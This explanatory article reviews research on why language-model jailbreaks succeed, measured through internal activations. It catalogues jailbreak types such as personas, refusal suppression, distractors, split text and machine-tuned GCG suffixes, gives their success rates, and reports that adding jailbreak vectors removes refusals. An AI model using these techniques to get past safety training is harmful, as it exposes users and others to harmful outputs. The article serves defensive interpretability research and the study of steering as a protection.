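# Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery on how jailbreaks change a language model's internal activations

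## The question the paper asks, and the models and jailbreaks it studies

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are changes to a prompt that make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks can look very different to a human reader. Some ask the model to play a villain, some hide the request among harmless tasks, and some add a string of gibberish found by a computer search.

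In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) asked whether different types of jailbreak have something in common inside the model, and their answer is a qualified yes. They measured the average change that one type of jailbreak causes in a model's internal activations, then subtracted that change while the model was processing a different type. This usually made the model refuse again. They also found that successful jailbreaks usually weaken an internal signal of harmfulness, though this does not explain all of their results.

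### Activations, directions and steering

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models studied here. Each layer updates the list by adding the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

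A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. The residual stream is the list of numbers for each token that the layers update in turn. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes it as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so anything a researcher adds at one layer carries forward to all later layers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives this as the reason steering is possible.

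A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so that moving the activations along a direction strengthens the concept. This is a working assumption with known exceptions. For example, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes that models represent the days of the week in a circle. Steering means changing the residual stream while the model runs, by adding a vector to encourage a behaviour or subtracting it to suppress the behaviour.

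Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). It is the vectors' dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths, so only direction counts. Suppose a model used just two numbers per token, and that jailbreak A shifted them by (3, 4) from their values for a plain harmful request, while jailbreak B shifted them by (4, 3). The dot product of the two shifts is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each shift has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

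When a user sends the request with jailbreak B, the model's activations move to (5, 3), five units from where the plain request left them. Subtracting A's shift brings them to (2, −1), 1.4 units from that starting point, which removes most of B's effect on the activations. If A's shift had been (−3, 4) instead, its cosine similarity with B's would have been 0, and subtracting it would have moved the activations to (8, −1), farther from the starting point than before.

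Real models use thousands of numbers per token. In that many dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so even a moderate cosine similarity can be meaningful. But similarity alone doesn't determine how a model will behave, so Ball and her co-authors tested both whether the vectors are alike and what subtracting them does. They took their method of building vectors from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which averaged over hundreds of contrasting pairs of prompts to reduce noise.

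### What researchers believed in 2023 and 2024

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the best-known explanation of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken*, without examining models' internal activations. They proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. For example, a jailbreak may tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic opening line. The model complies because the instruction is harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. In ordinary text, a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening, so the training in text prediction then favours continuing the answer. When Wei and his co-authors replaced the opening line with a plain greeting, the jailbreak's success rate on OpenAI's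 GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% of their 32 test requests.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model learns a skill but doesn't learn to refuse harmful requests that use it. This can happen because initial training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. Their main example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of requests that were written in Base64 and asked for a reply in Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not read the encoding.

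Both accounts concern training. Wei and colleagues could not examine the internals of the commercial models they attacked, so they described themselves as "limited to indirect confirmation of our hypotheses". They asked whether later work could interpret the results of safety training mechanistically. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for the failures as poorly understood. The two causes also do not answer Ball's question, because a role-play and a scrambled request could exploit different gaps in training and still shift the activations in the same direction.

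Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions to find a direction in the activations of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, that separates the two. The direction classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then applied two jailbreaks, a prompt telling the model to begin its answer agreeably and a machine-generated suffix. The prompt got past the model's refusals about half the time and the suffix did so in the vast majority of cases, yet the direction still separated harmful from harmless requests with over 90% accuracy. They concluded that the model had a consistent internal concept of harmfulness and that it must have complied for some reason other than a failure to detect harm.

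Ball and colleagues pointed out that this evidence came from two jailbreaks and one model, and suspected that other jailbreaks do affect the signal. The high accuracy also does not rule out that a jailbreak weakens the signal, because a much weaker signal can still separate two groups.

At the same time as Ball's team, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied refusal in 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that erasing one direction in a model's activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since complicated that result by showing that different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing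 too much.

### The prompts and the jailbreaks

The June 2024 version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, by Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, examined one model and 24 types of jailbreak (Nina Rimsky now publishes as Nina Panickssery). The October 2024 revision covered four models and 25 types. The version in the proceedings of the March 2026 EACL conference covers seven models and 26 types, and has a firmer conclusion in favour of a shared mechanism.

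The 2026 version uses 352 harmful prompts, most of them from Wei and colleagues. Wei's team had taken 32 requests from the safety tests of OpenAI and Anthropic, and added 317 written by GPT-4 that neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude v1.3 would answer. Without a jailbreak, the models in Ball's study refused the vast majority of the 352. When a model did answer a request without a jailbreak, Ball's team dropped that request from the steering tests.

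Most of the jailbreaks also come from Wei's collection. The table groups all 26 by the idea behind them, using the paper's names.

| Idea | Jailbreak types |
|---|---|
| Persona | AIM (an amoral adviser inside a story); `evil_confidant` (a confidant without ethics); `dev_mode_v2` (a pretended developer mode that adds an unrestricted answer); `prefix_injection` (a gleeful line that must open the answer) |
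| Style rules | `refusal_suppression` (a ban on apologies and typical refusal words); `style_injection_short` (no punctuation or long words); `style_injection_json` (an answer in the data format JSON) |
| Fiction and borrowed formats | `wikipedia` and `wikipedia_with_title` (an encyclopedia article on the request); `few_shot_json` (made-up training data for a content classifier) |
| Distraction | `distractors` (the request among unrelated writing tasks); `poems` (the request among exercises in verse) |
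| Split or disguised text | `payload_split` (pieces for the model to join); `disemvowel` (no vowels); `leetspeak` (symbols for letters); `auto_obfuscation` (the request presented as the model's own earlier abbreviation) |
| Italian | `italian` (the whole request in Italian); `it_question_eng_output`, `eng_question_it_output` and `eng_it_merged` (mixtures of Italian and English) |
| Machine-generated suffixes | GCG (a string that an algorithm tunes to one prompt and one model); `adversarial_suffix` (one fixed string for all prompts); `combination` (a hypothetical scenario, a ban on refusing and a suffix from a random search) |
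| Defused versions | `prefix_injection_hello`, `refusal_suppression_inv` and `distractors_negated` (jailbreaks from the rows above with the active part removed or reversed) |

Ball and colleagues left out Base64, a letter-substitution cipher, and attacks that take several turns or need control of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). Two of the disguises they kept, `disemvowel` and `leetspeak`, succeeded less than 20% of the time on every model, so the main analysis omits them. The main results therefore don't cover encoded text, Wei's clearest case of mismatched generalization.

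### The models

Measuring activations requires access to a model's internals, so all seven models are ones that anyone can download. They date from 2023 and 2024 and are small, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training ("13B" in a model's name means 13 billion). Many jailbreaks work on Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B, and the main analysis uses these four because it needs jailbreaks that succeed. Most of the collection fails on the other three, Meta's Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. For these three, the team added `combination`, an especially strong attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024.

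The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which a jailbreak gets a harmful answer. The AIM jailbreak succeeded on 340 prompts (96.59%) with Vicuna 13B and on one prompt (0.28%) with Llama 2 13B.

| ASR (%) | Vicuna 13B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 96.59 | 97.73 | 67.61 | 0.28 |
| GCG | 85.51 | 58.81 | 12.78 | not run |
| `distractors` | 79.26 | 64.20 | 78.13 | 29.83 |
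| `poems` | 32.67 | 30.11 | 62.78 | 14.49 |
| `italian` | 3.69 | 0.57 | 22.44 | 0.85 |
| `combination` | not run | not run | not run | 78.13 |

Even the susceptible models differ in which jailbreaks work on them. `poems` worked about twice as often on MPT 7B as on Vicuna 13B, while GCG, one of the strongest attacks on Vicuna, mostly failed on MPT. The team therefore chose a separate set of 12 to 14 effective jailbreak types for each of the four models.

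### How the team judged success

Two other models scored the answers. Llama Guard 2 8B is a classifier that Meta built to detect harmful content, and Llama 3 8B is a general chat model. The team gave Llama 3 8B Meta's list of prohibited uses and a scale from 0 to 5, on which 5 meant that the answer completely fulfilled the harmful request. Ball and colleagues took the higher of the two models' scores and counted anything above 4 as a success. This rule tends to overcount successes, because a mistakenly high score from either model is enough for an answer to count.

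The judges overcounted successful jailbreaks in several cases. Llama 3 8B has a recorded ASR of 100% for `few_shot_json`, but the model was only repeating the question. Qwen1.5 14B has an ASR of 85.51% for `payload_split`, but it often only repeated the request. The team found the same problem with `payload_split` on MPT 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and excluded all of these combinations from its experiments. It also excluded GCG and `dev_mode_v2` for MPT 7B, where the scores were low but still overstated the jailbreaks' success.

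The attack success rate (ASR) of 92.61% for `few_shot_json` on Vicuna 13B is doubtful. In the June 2024 version, Ball and colleagues warned that both judges overestimate it, because the jailbreak itself tells the model to repeat harmful examples. The 2026 version reports the same figure and keeps this jailbreak type in the main analysis. Such errors affect the main steering tests less, because the team checked those answers by hand as well as with Llama Guard.

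## Jailbreak vectors: how they are built, how alike they are, and what subtracting them does

A jailbreak vector is the average change that one type of jailbreak causes in a model's activations. Ball and colleagues built one for each effective jailbreak type on each model.

### Building a vector

The team paired a harmful request with a second prompt that added a jailbreak to the same request. In one example, the plain prompt asks which tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign, and the jailbroken prompt asks for an encyclopedia article on that question. They ran the model on both prompts and recorded the residual stream at the end of instruction, the last token position before the model's answer. By that point, attention has brought in information from the whole prompt.

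Subtracting the plain prompt's activations from the jailbroken prompt's gives the change for one request. Part of that change is peculiar to the request, so the team averaged over 282 requests:

jailbreak vector = (1/282) × Σ [a(request with jailbreak) − a(request alone)]

Here a(…) stands for the activations at the end of the instruction in one layer, and Σ means adding up the differences for all 282 requests. The team held out the other 70 of the 352 requests so that they could test the vectors on prompts not used to build them. They used a middle layer because earlier studies had found steering most effective there. This was layer 20 in the models with 13 or 14 billion parameters, layer 16 in those with 7 or 8 billion, and layer 14 in the smallest.

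*Representation Engineering* turned many differences into one vector by taking the direction along which they vary most, rather than their mean. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) explains how this can fail. If a jailbreak shifted every request by the same amount, the differences would not vary, so the method would find no direction, but their mean would equal the shift.

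The mean also reflects everything else a jailbreak changes consistently, such as prompt length and format. The vector for `wikipedia_with_title` presumably contains something about encyclopedia articles as well as whatever makes the jailbreak work.

### Prompts cluster by jailbreak type

The June 2024 version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* also examines the changes for individual prompts, before averaging. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that researchers can plot vectors with thousands of entries on a two-dimensional chart.

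In layer 20 of Vicuna 13B, prompts that used the same jailbreak formed a cluster, and jailbreaks that look similar to a human reader had neighbouring clusters. The four persona jailbreaks lay on one side, with `poems` and `distractors` close to them. `refusal_suppression` and `style_injection_short`, which both impose rules on the answer's wording, were together in one corner. Layer 40, near the model's output, looked much the same. Ball and Panickssery (2024) described the groups as persona modulation, fictional settings and style manipulation in *Jailbreak steering generalization*, a short summary for the forum LessWrong.

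These clusters are compatible with a common mechanism. Standard PCA subtracts the overall average before measuring variation, so a change that all the jailbreaks cause equally would not appear on the chart. The June version also noted that jailbreaks with different meanings could still trigger similar processes in the model. The 2026 version drops the clustering and relies on cosine similarity and steering.

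### How similar the vectors are

On the four susceptible models, all pairs of jailbreak vectors have positive cosine similarity, and the mean similarities are between 0.49 and 0.66. Similarity is highest on Qwen1.5 14B and Vicuna 13B. Ball and colleagues suggested that larger models may represent jailbreaks more consistently, though four models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences.

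These cosines are far above chance. The usual baseline, given in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), is that the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. For vectors with 4,096 entries, the standard deviation is about 0.016.

But in many language models, activations lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts produce similar vectors. Ball's team used two control vectors to check whether this explained the similarity they found among jailbreak vectors. One came from `italian`, a translation that rarely works as a jailbreak. The other, unrelated to jailbreaks, was the average difference in activations between happy and sad statements, over 203 pairs. The jailbreak vectors had markedly lower cosines with the Italian vector than with one another, and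 lower still with the happiness vector. The gap was smaller on MPT 7B than on the other models.

The controls make crowding an unlikely explanation, and so does the method. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* points out that subtracting one average activation from another cancels any constant present in all activations.

### Why unrelated jailbreaks could still look alike

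The high cosines may also have an explanation that Ball and colleagues do not discuss, inferred here from their formula. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so each jailbreak vector is the average activation for prompts with that jailbreak minus the average for the plain requests. The second average is the same for every jailbreak type, so any two jailbreak vectors share a component, whatever the jailbreaks do.

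Call the averages for two jailbreaks A and B, and the average for the plain requests P. Suppose the three have nothing in common, so that they are perpendicular to one another, and that each has length 1. The two jailbreak vectors are A − P and B − P, and their dot product is

(A − P) · (B − P) = A·B − A·P − P·B + P·P = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

Each vector has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/(√2 × √2), or 0.5. The vectors of two unrelated jailbreaks would therefore be about as similar as the lowest mean in the study.

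Real averages are not perpendicular, because all activations in a layer share a large part, but the subtraction removes that part and the argument applies to what is left. The exact cosine depends on the lengths. It would be 0.2 if A and B were twice as long as P, and 0.66, the highest mean in the study, if they were about 0.72 times as long. Without the lengths, nobody can say how much of the reported similarity comes from P.

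The happiness vector's low cosine similarity doesn't show whether the jailbreaks share a mechanism. The vector's formula does not contain P, so we would expect a low value either way.

The Italian vector does contain P and is the better control. But a harmful request in Italian is still a plain harmful request, and the model nearly always refuses it, so the average for Italian requests probably lies close to P. Subtracting P then removes most of what the Italian vector would otherwise share with the others. In the example above, suppose the Italian average also had length 1, with a cosine of 0.8 with P and 0 with A. The cosine between the Italian vector and A − P would then be about 0.22. So the objection also predicts a low cosine for Italian.

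The defused jailbreaks would be a closer control. For example, `distractors_negated` adds similar material to a request as `distractors` does, but succeeds on only 7% of prompts with Vicuna 13B, against 79% for the original. If both vectors were equally similar to the other jailbreak vectors, that similarity would have little to do with whether a jailbreak succeeds. The study does not report this comparison.

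Using the same requests for every vector could also raise the cosines. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured such an effect in a speech model, where directions for different emotions came from recordings of the same ten speakers. When the directions for two emotions came from separate halves of the speakers, about a third of their apparent similarity disappeared. Ball's team could run a similar check by splitting the 282 requests. The split would not remove P, however, because the two halves of the plain requests would have similar averages.

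### Subtracting one jailbreak's vector from another

Steering tests what the vectors do, so it gives stronger evidence than their geometry. For each jailbreak type, Ball and colleagues randomly chose 20 successful jailbreak prompts that they had not used to build that type's vector. The ASR on these prompts therefore started at 100%. They scaled all vectors to the same length, then subtracted one vector from the residual stream at every token position while the model processed the prompt and wrote its answer. They tested every vector on every jailbreak type, including the one it came from.

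As a control, they did the same with a random vector of equal length. Any large disturbance can break a jailbreak, and the random vector shows how often that happens.

| Model | Examples per vector | Average ASR after steering with jailbreak vectors (%) | ASR with the least effective vector (%) | ASR with the random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 260 | 2.28 | 13.08 (`wikipedia_with_title`) | 66.15 |
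| Vicuna 7B | 260 | 2.44 | 13.85 (`distractors`) | 56.54 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 240 | 0.11 | 0.83 (`evil_confidant`) | 61.25 |
| MPT 7B | 280 | 4.53 | 10.71 (`evil_confidant`) | 71.43 |
| Llama 2 13B | 37 | 0.00 | 0.00 (both vectors) | 80.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 2.50 | 5.00 (`distractors`) | 85.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 14.07 | 17.78 (`distractors`) | 57.22 |

Nearly every vector stopped nearly every type of jailbreak. On Qwen, the team tested each of the 12 vectors on 240 examples, and only three of those 2,880 attempts still produced a harmful answer. Models steered with a jailbreak vector mostly refused outright. The random vector added noise, and some answers no longer addressed the question. In one case it made Vicuna 13B answer every `distractors` prompt with only a line break, which the team had to count as a stopped jailbreak.

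The GCG result is the most surprising, because GCG suffixes are gibberish and share no theme with a role-play or a poem. The GCG vector stopped all 760 examples on the three models for which the team built one. The team added this vector late, after a reader of Ball and Panickssery's summary asked why machine-generated suffixes worked on only about 3% of prompts with Vicuna 13B, when their inventors had reported more than 95%. Panickssery replied that the team had reused existing suffixes without tuning them to the model and the prompt. The team then added a tuned version, which worked far better as a jailbreak.

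The least effective vector on Vicuna 13B came from `wikipedia_with_title`. Subtracting it stopped every example of its own type but left 35% of the AIM and `style_injection_short` examples working. The June 2024 version had reported that this vector was less similar to the others, so in this case lower similarity went with a weaker effect. On MPT 7B, the vector for the closely related `wikipedia` jailbreak left 55% of the `style_injection_short` examples working.

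The Llama results support the same conclusion but rest on few examples. Most jailbreaks in the collection fail on these models, so the team could use only two jailbreak types on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, and three on Llama 3.2 3B, with 15 to 20 successful examples of each. The results for Llama 3.2 3B also varied widely. Subtracting the `distractors` vector left an average ASR of 17.78%, with a standard deviation of about 31 points across the jailbreak types.

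### What the steering test leaves open

The random vector shows that noise alone does not explain the refusals, but it does not answer the objection about P, because a random vector does not contain P. Subtracting A − P means subtracting A and adding P, the average state of the model when it reads a harmful request that it will usually refuse. Subtracting any jailbreak vector therefore pushes the model towards that state, which might restore refusals even if the jailbreaks had nothing else in common.

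The June 2024 version partly tests this by steering with the Italian vector. With Vicuna 13B, the Italian vector lowered the ASR to an average of about 38% across the 12 jailbreak types, while the random vector left it at about 79%. The team had expected the Italian vector to act like noise, since the Italian translation hardly ever worked as a jailbreak. The 2026 version omits the Italian vector result.

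So a vector from a failed jailbreak can also make a model refuse again. The push towards P would explain this. Alternatively, translation into Italian may slightly weaken the tendency to refuse, though not enough to produce a harmful answer, and scaling the vector up to the common length may have magnified this effect.

On Vicuna 13B, even the least effective jailbreak vector did far better than the Italian vector, so the successful jailbreaks probably have something in common beyond being different from plain requests. The June version covered only that model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same is true of the others.

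Two vectors can also have the same effect on behaviour without pointing in the same direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found this while steering models to report their reasoning more faithfully. A vector built from one set of test questions also worked on another set, although its direction did not match those of vectors built from other questions. Two jailbreak vectors could likewise both lead to refusal through different mechanisms. The positive cosines between jailbreak vectors make this less likely, but those cosines are open to the objection about P.

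### Checks on layer and temperature

Ball's team repeated the steering on Qwen with other settings, judging the answers with Llama Guard alone. The ASR depended heavily on the layer. Averaged over the 12 jailbreak vectors, it was about 8% with steering at layer 15 and 10% at layer 25, but 69% at layer 4, where the random vector brought it nearly as low, to 77%. At layer 40 the average was 38%, but many answers were just one token repeated, so fewer harmful answers did not mean more refusals.

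The main tests always used the model's most probable next token, so the team also tried a temperature of 0.7, a common chatbot setting at which the model sometimes picks less probable ones. The results at layer 20 hardly changed. Subtracting 11 of the 12 vectors stopped every example, and subtracting the `wikipedia_with_title` vector left an ASR of 0.42%.

Adding jailbreak vectors instead of subtracting them has the opposite effect and makes the models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse.

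### Steering as a defence

Ball and colleagues suggested that jailbreak vectors could also protect deployed models. Subtracting a single vector all the time could block many kinds of jailbreak, perhaps including new ones, but it would also affect ordinary conversations.

Some steered answers became repetitive. With the AIM vector, for instance, Vicuna 13B refused a request about smuggling and then produced near-identical sentences about illegality. In June 2024, the team also steered Vicuna 13B on harmless questions, and it still answered them. However, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), an audit of vectors built with the same general method, found that steering made models refuse more harmless prompts.

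The team used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of academic and professional subjects, to measure how much subtracting jailbreak vectors reduced general ability. Accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points on the Vicuna models and MPT, and by up to 5 points on the Llama models. It fell by 16 points on Qwen, which would be far too much for a product.

Ball and colleagues replied that they had used one layer and one strength throughout, without tuning either. They cited a 2024 study by Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, who adjusted the strength of steering to how much of a feature was already present and distorted harmless prompts less. Tuning may well reduce the damage. But among the four susceptible models, Qwen had both the fewest remaining jailbreaks and the largest loss of accuracy, so the standard strength may have been too high for it. A lower strength might preserve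 Qwen's abilities but let more jailbreaks through. The team left that test to future work.

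## Whether jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model

The steering results suggest that different jailbreaks have something in common, but they don't show what it is. Ball and colleagues tested one possible shared effect, a weaker signal of harmfulness in the model's activations. Jailbreaks might work this way if models refuse when that signal is strong. *Representation Engineering* had found that such a signal remained under two jailbreaks on one model. Ball's team measured it under many more jailbreaks and on all seven of their models.

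### The harmfulness vector

The team needed pairs of questions that differed in harmfulness and in little else. They asked ChatGPT to turn each harmful question into a harmless one while keeping the opening, the main verb and as many other words as possible. In the examples they gave it, building a bomb became building a house, and hacking into someone's computer became hacking into one's own creativity. They then averaged the differences, using the same layer and token position as for the jailbreak vectors:

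harmfulness vector = average of [a(harmful question) − a(harmless rewording)]

The two questions in a pair have nearly the same structure and length, so these features largely cancel. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful and harmless instructions from separate collections, so differences in style could also affect their average.

To check that the vector affects behaviour, Ball's team added it to the residual stream while the models answered harmless questions. Vicuna 13B then refused to suggest online communities for gardeners, saying it could not promote illegal activities. Vicuna 7B would not say where to look for a job, and Qwen would not explain how to make a polite request. MPT 7B only partly refused a question about peaceful ways to work for social change. It declined to take a side, then listed several ways, including protests and voting. The team printed one answer for each of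 these four models and gave no refusal rates, whereas Arditi's team tested 100 harmless instructions.

The model may refuse because the vector represents harmfulness, which then leads to refusal, or because it represents the decision to refuse. Arditi's refusal direction, which has the same effect, is a similar difference in activations taken at the tokens that follow the instruction. Ball's team measured at one of those tokens, the tag that marks the end of the instruction. Later studies, such as *HARC* (2026), treat the two signals as separate. *HARC* takes the harmfulness direction from the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction from the tokens after it. Ball's harmfulness vector may well contain some of both signals.

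Activations at this position are closely tied to refusal, so Ball and her co-authors built an alternative vector by averaging the activations over all tokens of each instruction before taking the difference. They reached similar conclusions with it, though the drops in harmfulness were smaller on every susceptible model except MPT 7B.

### Reading harmfulness token by token

The team measured what they called a model's perception of harmfulness by taking the cosine similarity between its activations at each token and the harmfulness vector. They took a higher similarity to mean that the model represented the prompt as more harmful.

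For a harmful request without a jailbreak, the value starts very low and rises sharply towards the end of the instruction. In the October 2024 revision's example, it was still high at the start of the model's refusal and fell as the refusal went on. The June 2024 version gives a baseline of 0.55 for Vicuna 13B.

The harmfulness value at the end of the instruction is lower with a successful jailbreak than with a plain request. The 2026 version shows this for Vicuna 13B in a chart that averages the successful examples of each jailbreak type, from 20 tokens before the end of the instruction to 20 tokens after it. Every jailbreak type in the chart has a lower value than the plain requests. The other models show similar patterns, but the drop is much smaller on MPT 7B than on Vicuna 13B.

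On both Vicuna models and Qwen, the jailbreak vectors have moderately large negative cosine similarities with the harmfulness vector, which also suggests that jailbreaks make requests look less harmful to these models. MPT 7B is again the exception.

A jailbreak can lower the cosine without weakening the harmfulness signal, because the cosine also depends on everything else in the activations. Suppose a model used two numbers per token, only the first of which tracked harmfulness, and a plain request produced (3, 4). The cosine with the harmfulness direction would be 3/5, or 0.6. A jailbreak that raised only the second number, to 9.5, would lower the cosine to about 0.3 and leave the harmfulness component at 3. This can't be the whole explanation on the Vicuna models and Qwen, because their jailbreak vectors have negative cosines with the harmfulness direction, which means that the component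 itself falls on average.

But many changes to a prompt could make that component fall, whether or not they have anything to do with harm. The earlier objection about P, the average for plain harmful requests, applies here too. The jailbreak vector is A − P, and the harmfulness vector is approximately P − N, where N is the average for the harmless rewordings. If A, P and N had nothing in common and each had length 1, the dot product would be

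(A − P) · (P − N) = A·P − A·N − P·P + P·N = 0 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −1

Each vector has length √2, so the cosine would be −0.5. A prompt would therefore appear to suppress harmfulness even if it only moved the activations away from those for plain harmful requests.

Ball and colleagues reported no readings for harmless questions wrapped in the same jailbreaks, which would help to separate these possibilities. The gap between the readings for harmful and harmless questions should shrink if a jailbreak hides harmfulness, but stay the same if it lowers both equally. The test in *Representation Engineering* was closer to this comparison, because it measured whether harmful and harmless requests could still be told apart, and they could.

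### A larger drop does not mean a more effective jailbreak

The jailbreaks that weaken the harmfulness signal most do not succeed most often, so weakening it is not the whole mechanism. The largest drops come from `distractors` and `poems`, but `poems` succeeds on only 33% of prompts with Vicuna 13B, compared with 97% for AIM. On Qwen, `evil_confidant` lowers the signal only modestly but succeeds about 96% of the time.

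The June 2024 version also includes `disemvowel` and `leetspeak`, the two disguises that rarely work. On Vicuna 13B, their cosine similarities with the harmfulness vector were negative, far below the baseline, so low similarity is not enough for a jailbreak to succeed. Perhaps the model could not decode the altered text, in which case it would have detected little harm in the request but also been unable to give a useful answer.

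The comparison between drops and success rates is also limited because the team averaged the harmfulness readings over successful examples only, while the ASR covers all 352 prompts. For `poems` on Vicuna 13B, about a third of the prompts succeeded. These may include a larger share of mild requests, which would have had lower readings even without a jailbreak, whereas the baseline averages over all the harmful questions. Comparing successful and failed uses of the same jailbreak would avoid this problem, but the study does not do this.

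Ball and colleagues drew on the work of Wei and colleagues to offer two explanations for jailbreaks that succeed while making a request look only slightly less harmful to the model. The model may detect the harm but fail to refuse, which would be a case of mismatched generalization. Or the objective of following instructions may outweigh a harmfulness signal that is still fairly strong, which would be a case of competing objectives.

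In 2024 the team tried to test the second explanation by building a helpfulness vector for Vicuna 13B. They reasoned that a jailbreak might strengthen the model's tendency to be helpful just enough to outweigh the harm it recognised. Helpfulness varied inversely with both harmfulness and refusal, but the experiment could not show how jailbreaks alter the balance between them. The 2026 version omits this experiment.

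### Removing harmfulness from the jailbreak vectors

In October 2024, Ball and her co-authors acknowledged that their evidence on harmfulness was correlational. For the 2026 version they added an intervention. They removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and tested whether what remained could still stop jailbreaks. With v for the jailbreak vector and h for the harmfulness vector, the remainder, or residual vector, is

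r = v − [(v · h) / (h · h)] h

The fraction measures how much of h the jailbreak vector contains. Suppose h is (1, 2) and v is (3, −4). Then v · h = 3 − 8 = −5 and h · h = 1 + 4 = 5, so the fraction is −1. Subtracting −1 times h from v is the same as adding h, which gives r = (4, −2). The dot product of r and h is 4 − 4 = 0, so r has no component along the harmfulness direction.

Removing this component reduced the cosine similarities among the jailbreak vectors only slightly. Ball's team took this as a sign that the jailbreaks have something in common besides suppressing harmfulness. Some of the remaining similarity could again come from P, because the projection does not remove all of P. In the example with perpendicular averages, the vectors of two unrelated jailbreaks have a cosine of 0.5 before the projection and 0.33 after it.

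The team then repeated the steering experiment with the residual vectors. If jailbreak vectors stop other jailbreaks mainly by restoring the harmfulness signal, the residual vectors should be much worse at stopping them.

The team noted that the attack success rate did not return to 100%, so some shared effect must remain. But a random vector also stops some jailbreaks, so its success rate is a fairer baseline than 100%. The last column below, calculated from the team's averages, shows how much of the jailbreak vectors' advantage over the random vector remains with the residual vectors.

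| Model | ASR with jailbreak vectors (%) | ASR with residual vectors (%) | ASR with the random vector (%) | Advantage kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.28 | 47.95 | 66.15 | 28 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.44 | 39.74 | 56.54 | 31 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.11 | 29.58 | 61.25 | 52 |
| MPT 7B | 4.53 | 6.57 | 71.43 | 97 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.00 | 58.31 | 80.29 | 27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.50 | 18.75 (printed as 35.37) | 85.29 | 80 |
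| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.07 | 35.37 | 57.22 | 51 |

The summary table in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* appears to contain an error in the row for Llama 3 8B. It lists an attack success rate (ASR) of 35.37% with a standard deviation of 26.87 points, the same figures as for Llama 3.2 3B in the next row. The detailed results list two residual vectors for Llama 3 8B, with ASRs of 37.50% and 0.00%, which average 18.75%. For the other six models, the summary and the detailed results agree to within two percentage points. Correcting the error halves the reported increase for Llama 3 8B, from about 33 points to 16, which weakens the evidence that its jailbreak vectors depend on harmfulness.

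Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors reduced their advantage by roughly 70% on the two Vicuna models and Llama 2 13B, and by about half on Qwen and Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama figures are again based on few examples.

The projection had almost no effect on MPT 7B, which is unsurprising because the model's jailbreak vectors had little overlap with the harmfulness vector to begin with. Jailbreaks on MPT may share some other mechanism, or the harmfulness vector may capture harmfulness poorly on that model. MPT's partial refusal when the team added the harmfulness vector gives some support to the second explanation, but it is a single example.

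Results also varied widely around these averages, depending on the jailbreak type. On Vicuna 13B, the residual vector from `style_injection_short` left an ASR of 10%, while the one from `few_shot_json` left 71%, slightly worse than the random vector. On Qwen, the residual vector from `wikipedia_with_title` left 85%, while the one from GCG left only 6%. Some jailbreak vectors therefore contain much more than others of whatever they share beyond harmfulness.

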